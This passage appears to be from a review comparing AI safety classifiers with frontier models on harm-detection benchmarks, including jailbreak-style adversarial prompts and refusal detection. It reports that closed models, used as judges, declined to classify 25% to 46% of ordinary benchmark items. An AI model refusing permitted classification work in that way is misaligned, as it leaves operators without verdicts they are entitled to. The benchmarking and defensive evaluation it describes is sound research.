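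GPT-4's score on this benchmark is uncertain, because the main results table lists 86.1 but Rao and colleagues give 83.0 in the appendix. GPT-4's reported average over the four public response benchmarks, 82.0, is consistent with 83.0 but not with 86.1. However, the text places WildGuard ahead of GPT-4 on two of the four benchmarks, which is correct if the score is 86.1. If it is 83.0, WildGuard is ahead on three. A copying error in the main table seems more likely, since GPT-4's HarmBench score, in the neighbouring column, is also 86.1. BeaverDam and MD-Judge score higher than GPT-4 in either case.

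On WildGuardTest responses, BeaverDam falls to 63.4 while GPT-4 scores 77.3, so BeaverDam trails by 14 points on unfamiliar data after leading by 4 to 7 points on familiar data. BeaverDam's drop from 89.9 to 63.4 exaggerates the loss, because harmful responses are much rarer in WildGuardTest and every classifier in the table except OpenAI's service has a lower F1 there. The comparison with GPT-4 avoids this problem because both models are scored on the same items. BeaverDam also does badly on HarmBench responses, scoring 58.4 to GPT-4's 86.1.

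MD-Judge does much better than BeaverDam. It scores 76.8 on WildGuardTest responses, half a point below GPT-4 and ahead of WildGuard. Its training data came from a wider mix of sources, including attack-style questions, which is the most obvious explanation for why it transfers and BeaverDam does not. But the two guards also have different base models, so the comparison can't show whether the training data made the difference.

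The same thing happens on HarmBench responses, where the top score, 87.0, belongs to a classifier that the HarmBench team built to score its own benchmark. The team trained Mistral-7B to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. The classifier scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on HarmBench responses, where GPT-4 scores 86.1, but it scores only 60.1 on WildGuardTest responses, 17 points below GPT-4.

SafeRLHF, a dataset with the same questions as BeaverTails, is harder for nearly every model. Rao and colleagues kept only questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, and took one of each, so a classifier gains nothing by judging only the question. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7. GPT-4 scores 67.9, MD-Judge 64.7 and WildGuard 64.2, and only BeaverDam, at 72.1, is well above 66.7. A cautious classifier with few false alarms can also fall below 66.7, so a low F1 here doesn't prove that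 a classifier is guessing. Still, the low scores raise the possibility that the high scores on BeaverTails come partly from recognising bad questions.

### Direct and adversarial prompts

WildGuardTest divides its prompts into direct ones and adversarial ones, and Rao and colleagues report F1 for each half.

| Classifier | Direct prompts | Adversarial prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | −6.2 |
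| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | −11.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 82.0 | 74.5 | −7.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 77.9 | 62.9 | −15.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | −39.5 |
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | −37.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.3 | 6.8 | −9.5 |
| Flagging everything | 63 | 60 | −3 |

The base rate explains very little of these drops, because it is similar in both sets: about 46% of the direct prompts and 43% of the adversarial ones are harmful. This is also why the bottom row hardly changes. The disguise must account for most of the rest.

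Llama Guard's score of 32.6 corresponds to very low recall. It caught between 19% of the harmful adversarial prompts, if every prompt it flagged was harmful, and 26%, if its flags were no better than random picks, so it missed at least 7 in 10. Llama Guard 2 is much better on direct prompts, but its score drops even more when the same kinds of request are framed as a story or a role. Neither guard's developers seem to have trained it much on such material. The score of the Defensive Aegis-Guard, a further-trained Llama Guard, drops far less, though this may be partly because it flags a lot of prompts.

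Rao and colleagues emphasise WildGuard's 3.9-point lead over GPT-4 on adversarial prompts more than any other result. However, the same pipeline produced both the training and the test prompts. WildGuard trained on about 31,500 adversarial prompts from that pipeline, half of them harmless, so its training included many examples of the jailbreak tactics in the test. GPT-4 had no such training and still came second. On direct prompts, which also came from WildGuard's pipeline, GPT-4 led by 1.7 points.

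WildGuard's advantage in classifying adversarial prompts also does not extend to classifying the responses to them. On those responses, GPT-4 scored 73.6, WildGuard 68.4 and MD-Judge 67.7. On responses to direct prompts, MD-Judge led with 85.0, while WildGuard (81.5) and GPT-4 (81.3) were nearly tied.

Rao and colleagues also tried WildGuard as a working filter around a chatbot, Tulu-2, on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts.

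| Filter around Tulu-2 | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

WildGuard is far ahead of the other guards, and its 0.4% is a single harmless prompt. Unlike F1, these two columns also separate missed attacks from false alarms. But the prompts come from WildJailbreak, a dataset that overlapping researchers made with the same method of combining jailbreak tactics, so the test data is again not independent of WildGuard. GPT-4 was used only to decide whether the chatbot had complied, not as a filter, so the experiment can't show whether WildGuard would protect a chatbot better than GPT-4 would. The comparison lacks a set of adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless,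 from another team's pipeline. ToxicChat has 91 adversarial prompts in its human-labelled part, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for them.

### Refusal detection

The third task is to decide whether a response refuses the request. Developers need this to measure over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless questions. In Rao and colleagues' example, a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A correct answer and a refusal that mistakes the question for one about violence are both harmless, so a harm classifier can't distinguish them.

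GPT-4 is clearly better at this than WildGuard.

| Classifier | WildGuardTest | WildGuardTest, harmful prompts only | XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4 | 93.9 | 98.1 |
| WildGuard | 88.6 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, a small refusal classifier | 70.1 | 84.1 | 74.3 |
| List of refusal phrases | 66.3 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.8 | 82.2 | 64.1 |

Llama Guard 2 has no output for refusals, so Rao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the guard classified it as safe and as compliance if the guard classified it as harmful. This works acceptably for harmful requests, since a safe response is usually a refusal. When harmless requests are included, Llama Guard 2's score falls almost to 50, the score for labeling every response a refusal.

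WildGuard and GPT-4 are level on harmful prompts, so GPT-4's lead has to come from the harmless ones, where a response may open with a warning and then help, or correct a false assumption in the question. WildGuard's developers had noticed that an early version stumbled on such cases and added training examples for them. The human annotators also had detailed rules. A response that does some of the tasks and declines others counts as a refusal, for instance, and one that first refuses and then answers anyway does not. GPT-4 got none of these rules, only the question whether the response answers the request or refuses it. That it won anyway suggests that people broadly agree on what a refusal is, and that a frontier model needs little instruction when the categories are this widely shared. (GPT-4 also helped to check the test labels, which may have favoured it a little.)

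### How far the parity claim holds

Rao and colleagues conclude that WildGuard's performance is "beating or on par with GPT-4" across all three tasks. The percentages they report for its leads mix relative differences with differences in F1 points. The 1.8% lead on public prompt benchmarks and the 1.1% lead on WildGuardTest prompts are relative differences, equal to 1.5 and 1.0 points of F1. The 3.9% lead on adversarial prompts is in points. Ai2, the research institute that released WildGuard, gives that lead as 4.8% in its announcement, which is the relative difference.

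WildGuard and GPT-4 have 13 head-to-head F1 scores: six for prompt harm, five for response harm and two for refusals. Each model scores higher in six. The winner on the remaining one, BeaverTails, depends on which of GPT-4's two printed scores is correct. Most of the gaps are under 4 points, and some are tiny. WildGuard's one-point lead on WildGuardTest prompts is roughly 20 prompts out of about 1,700.

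The results look different from task to task. Rao and colleagues also trained five other open models on WildGuard's data, which gives a rough idea of what would hold with a different base model.

| Measure | GPT-4 | WildGuard | Range of the five other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public average | 84.6 | 86.1 | 85.9 to 87.0 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuardTest | 87.9 | 88.9 | 88.2 to 89.5 |
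| Response harm, public average | 82.0 | 82.4 | 78.8 to 81.8 |
| Response harm, WildGuardTest | 77.3 | 75.4 | 75.0 to 78.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 92.4 | 88.6 | 86.6 to 90.1 |

Every version of WildGuard loses to GPT-4 on refusals but beats it on prompts, so the small lead on prompts does not depend on the base model. On responses, the released WildGuard is 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4 on the public average, or half a point behind if GPT-4's BeaverTails score is really 86.1. The five alternative versions are behind GPT-4 in both cases. "On par" is a fair description for responses, though slightly generous to WildGuard, but not for refusals, where GPT-4 leads by about 4 to 5 points.

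Two thirds of WildGuard's 1.5-point lead over GPT-4 on the public prompt average comes from one benchmark, the 359-prompt Aegis test set, where WildGuard scores 89.4 and GPT-4 scores 84.4. Without that benchmark, the lead would be 0.6 points. WildGuard's training data include the 3,099 prompts of the matching Aegis training set, with new labels from GPT-4. When Rao and colleagues left out this and other annotator-written material, WildGuard's score on the Aegis test set fell to 79.4, below GPT-4's.

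The average also makes GPT-4 look better against the older guards than the scores on individual benchmarks do. Rao and colleagues write that no open baseline outperforms GPT-4 on prompts, which is true of the averages, where GPT-4 has 84.6 and the two Aegis-Guards have 80.0 each. But two of the five benchmarks, HarmBench and the 100-prompt SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts, and GPT-4 scores 100 on both. A program that flags everything would average 70 across the five, not far below Llama Guard's 74.4. On the three benchmarks that also contain harmless prompts, WildGuard averages 77.4, the Permissive Aegis-Guard 76.9 and GPT-4 74.4.

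That doesn't make the Permissive Aegis-Guard the better classifier overall. It missed nearly half of the HarmBench prompts, and it scored 16 points below GPT-4 on WildGuardTest prompts, where flagging too much would have lowered GPT-4's score considerably. One of its three mixed benchmarks is also the Aegis test, which comes from the same project as the guard. But ToxicChat is the only one of these test sets made up entirely of real users' requests, and there three guards, including a 7-billion-parameter one from early 2024, had a higher F1 than this version of GPT-4 with this instruction.

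The parity claim is therefore reasonable for prompts, including on benchmarks with no closely related dataset in WildGuard's training data. WildGuard is 2.5 points ahead of GPT-4 on ToxicChat, 1.6 ahead on the OpenAI set, 1.1 behind on HarmBench and 0.5 behind on SimpleSafetyTests. That was a strong result in June 2024 for a free model with 7 billion parameters. But the comparison covers only one release of GPT-4, given one brief instruction. Meta had measured GPT-4 at 84.2 on the OpenAI set, so beating a score of 70.5 there is weak evidence that a guard had caught up with what GPT-4 could do.

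## Newer frontier models on the same benchmarks

By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger general models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but stronger models do not necessarily judge harm better. The 2024 models mostly did no better than GPT-4 on the benchmarks that Rao and colleagues had used. GPT-5, from 2025, did much better on ToxicChat but not on the OpenAI set, and the guard classifiers had also improved by then.

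### GuardReasoner and the closed models of 2024

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025, has the widest test of the 2024 models. It compares five closed general models with 13 open guards on detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The closed models are GPT-4, GPT-4o, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were each tested twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

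The paper also introduces its own guard, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It builds on Meta's Llama models and comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its 127,544 training examples come from the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example after being given the correct label, so the guard could learn to match the labels better than GPT-4o does by itself.

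The table gives F1 × 100 for prompt harm using the benchmarks' original labels. The average weights each benchmark by its number of items, so ToxicChat counts for 41% of it and SimpleSafetyTests for 1%.

| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.8 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 99.5 | 76.6 |
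| GPT-4, step by step | 69.6 | 82.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 100 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 62.3 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 98.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| o1-preview | 57.7 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 100 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 63.2 | 79.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.8 | 63.4 | 80.2 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 100 | 72.7 |
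| Llama Guard 3 | 53.1 | 79.7 | 98.9 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 99.5 | 68.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.9 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 57.7 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 78.0 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 72.4 | 70.1 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 99.5 | 81.1 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4 has a higher average than any of the four newer closed models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises GPT-4o's average by 8 points, mostly through gains on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, but adds almost nothing to GPT-4's. The best closed result, GPT-4o with reasoning, is level with WildGuard, which was half a year old by then and classifies without step-by-step reasoning.

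GuardReasoner 8B is 3.1 points ahead of that, but it had trained on the training halves of three of the six benchmarks. On the OpenAI set, the largest of the other three, it trails GPT-4 by 9 points. The average over the OpenAI set, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, weighted as before, is 82.5 for GPT-4 with reasoning and 75.7 for GuardReasoner 8B. The OpenAI set makes up most of that average, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two, but the guard's lead on prompts clearly depends on the benchmarks it trained on.

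The lead on responses is sturdier.

| Classifier | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 79.7 | 59.4 | 80.3 | 91.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 66.0 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
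| o1-preview | 76.4 | 66.6 | 80.0 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5 | 69.3 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 10.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 67.8 | 87.7 | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| BeaverDam | 58.4 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 83.6 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| MD-Judge | 81.6 | 64.7 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
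| GuardReasoner 8B | 85.5 | 70.0 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

GuardReasoner 8B beats every closed model on all five benchmarks, including HarmBench (by 1 point) and XSTest (by 3 points), which are not in its training data. MD-Judge and WildGuard, both from 2024, also have higher averages than any closed model here.

Claude's F1 of 10.7 on WildGuardTest can't be a fair measure of its ability. About 17% of the responses are harmful, so flagging every response would score 29, and a score of 10.7 means Claude missed at least two thirds of the harmful ones. Yet the same model scored higher than GPT-4 on BeaverTails, so a fault in the instruction or in how Claude's output was read seems more likely than poor judgment. Without WildGuardTest, Claude's average would be 78.3, the highest of the closed models. The o1-preview results are also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues tested it on only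 5% of each benchmark (at least 100 items) to save money. Its ToxicChat score probably rests on fewer than 20 harmful prompts.

The GuardReasoner paper's main claim is that its 8B model beats GPT-4o with reasoning by an average of 5.74% across the three tasks. The averages in its table are 84.09 and 78.62, a difference of 5.47 points, so the 5.74 figure probably has two digits swapped. Two other closed models in the table average higher than GPT-4o with reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 79.94 and GPT-4 with reasoning averages 79.85, so GuardReasoner 8B leads the best closed model by about 4 points. On refusals alone, GPT-4 ranks first with 90.3, slightly ahead of GuardReasoner's 90.0.

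### Items that a judge refuses to classify

The closed models often declined to classify a text, apparently because the text was harmful. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 refused 25% of items, GPT-4o 37%, o1-preview 40%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%. Liu and colleagues counted every refused item as "harmful", or as "refusal" in the refusal task.

This rule counts a refusal as correct when the item is harmful, so refusing never lowers a judge's score on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful. On ToxicChat, refusing safe prompts can lower the score a lot. The version used here has 362 harmful prompts and 2,491 safe ones, so a judge that refused one safe prompt in ten and made no other mistake would have 249 false alarms and an F1 of 74.

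The rule may explain most of Claude's low score on that benchmark. If Claude refused 46% of the ToxicChat prompts, those refusals alone would flag about 1,310 of them. Even if the refusals included every harmful prompt, Claude's F1 could not exceed about 43, which is close to the 43.7 it scored. This is only suggestive, because the 46% is an average over many benchmarks. The same calculation gives a maximum F1 of 51 for GPT-4o and 46 for Gemini. Both scored well above that, so they must have refused ToxicChat prompts less often than other items.

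The rule is a reasonable way to test a filter, because an operator who gets no verdict would probably block the message, and a model that refuses to classify a third of the items would be awkward to deploy however accurate it is on the rest. But it's a poor test of whether Claude or Gemini can tell harmful text from harmless text. That would require scores on the items they did classify, or at least refusal rates for each benchmark, and the paper gives only the averages.

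### GPT-5 beside OpenAI's own guards

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (October 2025) reports GPT-5 scores on two of the benchmarks. This technical report evaluates two guards with downloadable weights, which OpenAI made by further training its open general models, gpt-oss. Each guard reads a policy, reasons about it in writing and then labels the text. OpenAI compared the guards with the original gpt-oss models, the reasoning version of GPT-5 and Safety Reasoner, an in-house classifier. The smaller guard has about 20 billion parameters and the larger about 120 billion, which is well above the usual size for a guard.

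| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Several policies at once, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 | 43.2 |
| Safety Reasoner (in-house) | 82.8 | 81.3 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no guard training | 80.4 | 76.7 | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no guard training | 78.7 | 75.9 | 32.1 |

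GPT-5 scored 81.0 on ToxicChat, 11 points above GPT-4's score in the GuardReasoner test, and as far as outsiders know it was not trained on ToxicChat. This gain is the clearest sign in these results that general models have improved at the task. But some of it may come from the instruction, which OpenAI wrote by hand from its internal policies. The report also doesn't specify which version of the ToxicChat test set it used.

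The 20B guard is 1.1 points behind GPT-5 on ToxicChat, a difference of about ten misjudged prompts, and 3.1 points ahead on the OpenAI set. The guard has some advantage on the OpenAI set because OpenAI labelled it in 2022 under its own policies and tested all the models with its current internal policies, which it presumably also used in training its guards. The last column is OpenAI's internal test, where a text counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every policy it was given. GPT-5 and the 20B guard are level on that test, and Safety Reasoner is far ahead of both.

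Guard training added about 4 points to the 20B model's score on each public benchmark, which brought it level with a much stronger general model. But OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its new guards. The company also found that the reasoning takes too much time and compute to run on all content, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that goes to Safety Reasoner.

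### Comparisons with light models, or with none

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) compares its 7-billion-parameter guard for text and images with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It describes the guard's safety verdicts as comparable to those of closed large models, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the cheaper, faster versions in their families. On text prompts, GPT-4o-mini averages 91.0, ProGuard 90.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GuardReasoner 8B 89.8 each. On text responses, GuardReasoner 8B leads with 84.4, followed by ProGuard and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 81.3 each and GPT-4o-mini with 73.6.

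These figures aren't comparable with those in other papers. Yu and colleagues list F1 scores between 89 and 96 on ToxicChat for every prompt classifier they tested. Their score for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is 93.7, while OpenAI measured 79.9. Their score for Llama Guard 3 is 91.6, while the GuardReasoner paper lists 53.1. The most likely explanation is that they used a class-weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts, weighted by the number of prompts in each group. Nearly all ToxicChat prompts are safe, so the result mostly measures how well a classifier recognises harmless text. On the full test set, a program that labels everything safe would score about 89 by this measure and 0 by the usual F1.

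The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports no results for frontier models. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The table shows how the choice of mode affects the 8B model's results on prompts.

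| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Better mode for each benchmark | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
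| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

Qwen Team reports the 90.0, choosing the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores. The two averages above it are calculated from the published figures. In either mode alone, the guard scores slightly below PolyGuard, an older multilingual guard. On responses, the mode makes little difference, and the 8B version is about 4 points ahead of WildGuard in strict mode too.

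How Qwen3Guard would compare with GPT-5 also depends on the mode. In loose mode, its scores on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set are each about 2 points above those OpenAI measured for GPT-5, and in strict mode they are 11 to 12 points below. An operator who knows which policy applies can fairly choose the mode in advance, but a fair comparison would then require an equally strict instruction for GPT-5.

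*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters. The guard reads the text and the possible labels together and scores all the labels in one pass, without generating any words. It takes 26 milliseconds on short texts, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its average F1 is 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks and 82.7 on four response benchmarks, close to the 88.0 and 82.4 listed for WildGuard.

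The results table from Zaratiana and colleagues compares their new guard with six others, whose scores are identical to those in the Qwen3Guard report, so they probably copied them. They describe all the scores as macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for safe items. But WildGuard's scores are F1 for the harmful class alone, so the new guard and the others may not have been measured in the same way. ToxicChat, where the comparison would have been most informative, is not included.

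### Tests of frontier models from 2026

A search of papers up to December 2026 found no scores for any 2026 frontier model on ToxicChat, the OpenAI set, BeaverTails or WildGuardTest, though researchers have tested such models as judges of harm on other material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the closest comparison. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other general models against specialised guards on a new data set, drawn partly from older benchmarks, including the OpenAI set. The best systems of both kinds detected 93% to 96% of plain harmful requests and answers, with no significant difference between them. However, the data set excluded borderline cases, where two good classifiers would be most likely to differ.

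*DeTox-Fed* (2026) tests even newer models on conversations from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the expensive models, while Claude Opus 5 did worse than the far cheaper GPT-5.4 mini on one of the two platforms. Other papers test models on different tasks. In *OSGuard* (2026), for example, Gemini 3 Pro and competing models judge the actions of computer-using agents.

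Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, used text from the familiar benchmarks but replaced the labels, and their frontier model was GPT-5. They collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, graded each for severity on a five-step scale, and scored the classifiers at three different cutoffs between safe and unsafe. They told GPT-5 the cutoff and tuned the guards' thresholds separately for each setting. GPT-5's F1 fell by over 8% between its best and worst settings, and Qwen3Guard's fell by 19.2% on prompts.

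Each F1 score falls partly because the share of items that count as unsafe drops from half in the strictest setting to a quarter in the loosest. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate in both settings would lose between 4 and 5 points from this change alone. GPT-5 may therefore have handled the changing definition of unsafe rather well, and better than Qwen3Guard, which faced the same change in base rate.

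### Old GPT-4 scores in new papers

Guard developers who include a frontier model often choose an old one. The closed general models in *ConsisGuard* (2026), published in May, are GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and o1-preview, the same five families as in the GuardReasoner test. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), published the same month, includes GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *Opir* (2026) compare their guards with other guards.

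Some papers also copy the old scores. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, September 2026) presents a classifier of 12.6 million parameters that reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier reaches an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails, and the paper's table lists this beside 86.1 for GPT-4, a figure credited to the WildGuard paper of June 2024. By the time *Safety Beyond the Interface* came out, nobody outside OpenAI could rerun that release of GPT-4.

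The 86.1 is also probably a copying error, and with the 83.0 from the WildGuard paper's appendix the new classifier would be level with GPT-4 instead of 3.4 points behind. (The two may not have judged the same BeaverTails items either. Rao and colleagues used a sample of about 3,000 pairs, and Khatri and colleagues don't specify which part of the data their score comes from.)

GPT-4's results differed greatly between the two large tests on these benchmarks, so copying its score does more harm than it would if the score were stable.

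| Benchmark | GPT-4 in the WildGuard test, 2024 | GPT-4 in the GuardReasoner test, 2025 | GPT-5 in OpenAI's test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.3 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.5 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
| HarmBench prompts | 100 | 78.7 | – |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 87.9 | 79.7 | – |
| BeaverTails responses | 86.1 or 83.0 | 80.1 | – |
| WildGuardTest responses | 77.3 | 65.5 | – |

GPT-4 caught all 239 HarmBench prompts in the first test but only about 155 in the second, even though the second counted its refusals as catches. The two tests used different instructions and may have used different releases of GPT-4. Most of the older guards have the same scores in both papers, to the decimal, so how GPT-4 compares with them depends on which paper is used.

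Whether a guard beats GPT-4 can therefore depend on which paper its developers take GPT-4's score from. GuardReasoner 8B scores 72.0 on the OpenAI set, 1.5 points above the 2024 figure for GPT-4 and 9.4 points below the 2025 one. On WildGuardTest, the later figure favors the guard instead, widening WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on prompts from 1 point to 9.

Comparisons with GPT-4 mislead readers who take it to stand for the frontier. A guard that scores 75 on ToxicChat beats both published GPT-4 scores by at least 5 points but is 6 points below GPT-5, which is itself no longer a current model. Guard developers have had two more years to adopt better base models and to train on the public training halves of these benchmarks, while the GPT-4 figure still comes from one instruction used in 2024. To support a claim about today's frontier, they would have to run a current model on the same items,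 with the policy written into its instruction, and report its refusals separately.

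## Independent evaluations across many datasets

Most of the tests so far came from teams presenting their own guard. Outsiders ran three broader comparisons: GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre; Safety-Flag, from a researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology; and a test by the company Artificial Analysis. These evaluators have less reason to favour a particular guard, but none of their comparisons ranks a frontier model beside the guards. The general-purpose models they tested are mostly small ones that anyone can download.

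### How GuardBench chose its data and models

For GuardBench, released in November 2024, Bassani and Sanchez considered over 100 datasets on chatbot safety and kept 35. They required the data to be public, in English and under a permissive licence. They excluded social media posts, which differ from chatbot conversations, and datasets labelled by automatic tools such as Perspective API. They kept ToxicChat, although Perspective API had marked part of it as safe. The English datasets range from 40 prompts to about 25,000 conversations.

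Besides the four translations, they created a fifth new dataset of 22,180 question-answer pairs. They told an uncensored open model to answer unsafe questions either safely or unsafely, labeled each answer according to that instruction, and checked a sample by hand. Native speakers rated about 100 translated prompts per language, and the average rating was above four out of five.

GuardBench lists 13 models, but two of these are the same general model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with different policies. Bassani and Sanchez prompted it to check for harm using an instruction written by its developer. The other 11 are five guards of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a much smaller guard trained on ToxicChat, and five older filters for comments on social platforms. Bassani and Sanchez tested no closed models. They also tested nothing larger than about 8 billion parameters, citing hardware limits. Their results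 therefore can't show whether guards beat GPT-4 or any later frontier model.

### An untrained model of the same size

GuardBench shows how much guard training adds when models are the same size. Mistral, which had no training for harm detection, scored higher than the first Llama Guard on 22 of the 36 English datasets. Llama Guard scored higher on nearly all the datasets about hate and stereotypes, which its training had covered, while Mistral scored higher on most collections of general harmful questions and on seven of the eight conversation datasets.

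Newer guards did better. Llama Guard 2 beat Mistral on 22 of the 28 English prompt datasets but lost to it on all six datasets of longer conversations. MD-Judge, which is built on a Mistral model of the same size, beat Mistral on 33 of the 36 datasets. Mistral improved a lot when Bassani and Sanchez gave it MD-Judge's policy text, so some of MD-Judge's lead came from that text rather than from its training.

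These results make Llama Guard's early lead over GPT-4 look less impressive. It had led by six to eight points on Meta's own data, but on other people's data it roughly matched a model of its own size that had not been trained for the task. Most likely, it had learned Meta's six categories well but not much about harm outside them.

Bassani and Sanchez also complained that recent guard papers, including the Llama Guard paper, don't compare guard models with general-purpose models. That is not quite right for the Llama Guard paper, which has the GPT-4 results in its appendix.

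### Strict guards and datasets with only unsafe prompts

The strict version of Aegis-Guard, listed in GuardBench as "Llama Guard Defensive", looks like one of the two best prompt classifiers. Excluding the second Mistral run, it ranks first or joint first on 15 of the 19 datasets that contain only unsafe prompts. But it never ranks first on the nine English prompt datasets that also contain safe prompts.

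Much of the model's success therefore comes from unsafe-only datasets, where false alarms can't lower the score. Bassani and Sanchez noticed the problem on XSTest, where the model scored 78.3 and Llama Guard 2 scored 89.1, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from the unsafe-only datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure, which gives strict guards the same advantage.

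### How narrow training shows up

A guard can perform very well on one dataset and very poorly on another. The table shows some of the largest differences, with F1 or recall multiplied by 100. An asterisk marks a model trained on the training half of the same dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Toxic Chat T5 | Detoxify Multilingual | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | MD-Judge | Mistral-7B | Flagging everything |
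|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, F1 | 82.2* | 32.1 | 56.1 | 42.2 | 81.6* | 41.5 | 13 |
| BeaverTails, F1 | 44.8 | 23.6 | 68.6 | 75.5 | 88.7* | 69.6 | 71 |
| HarmBench, recall | 30.0 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 81.2 | 67.5 | 51.6 | 100 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks), recall | 21.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 86.7 | 73.9 | 35.6 | 100 |
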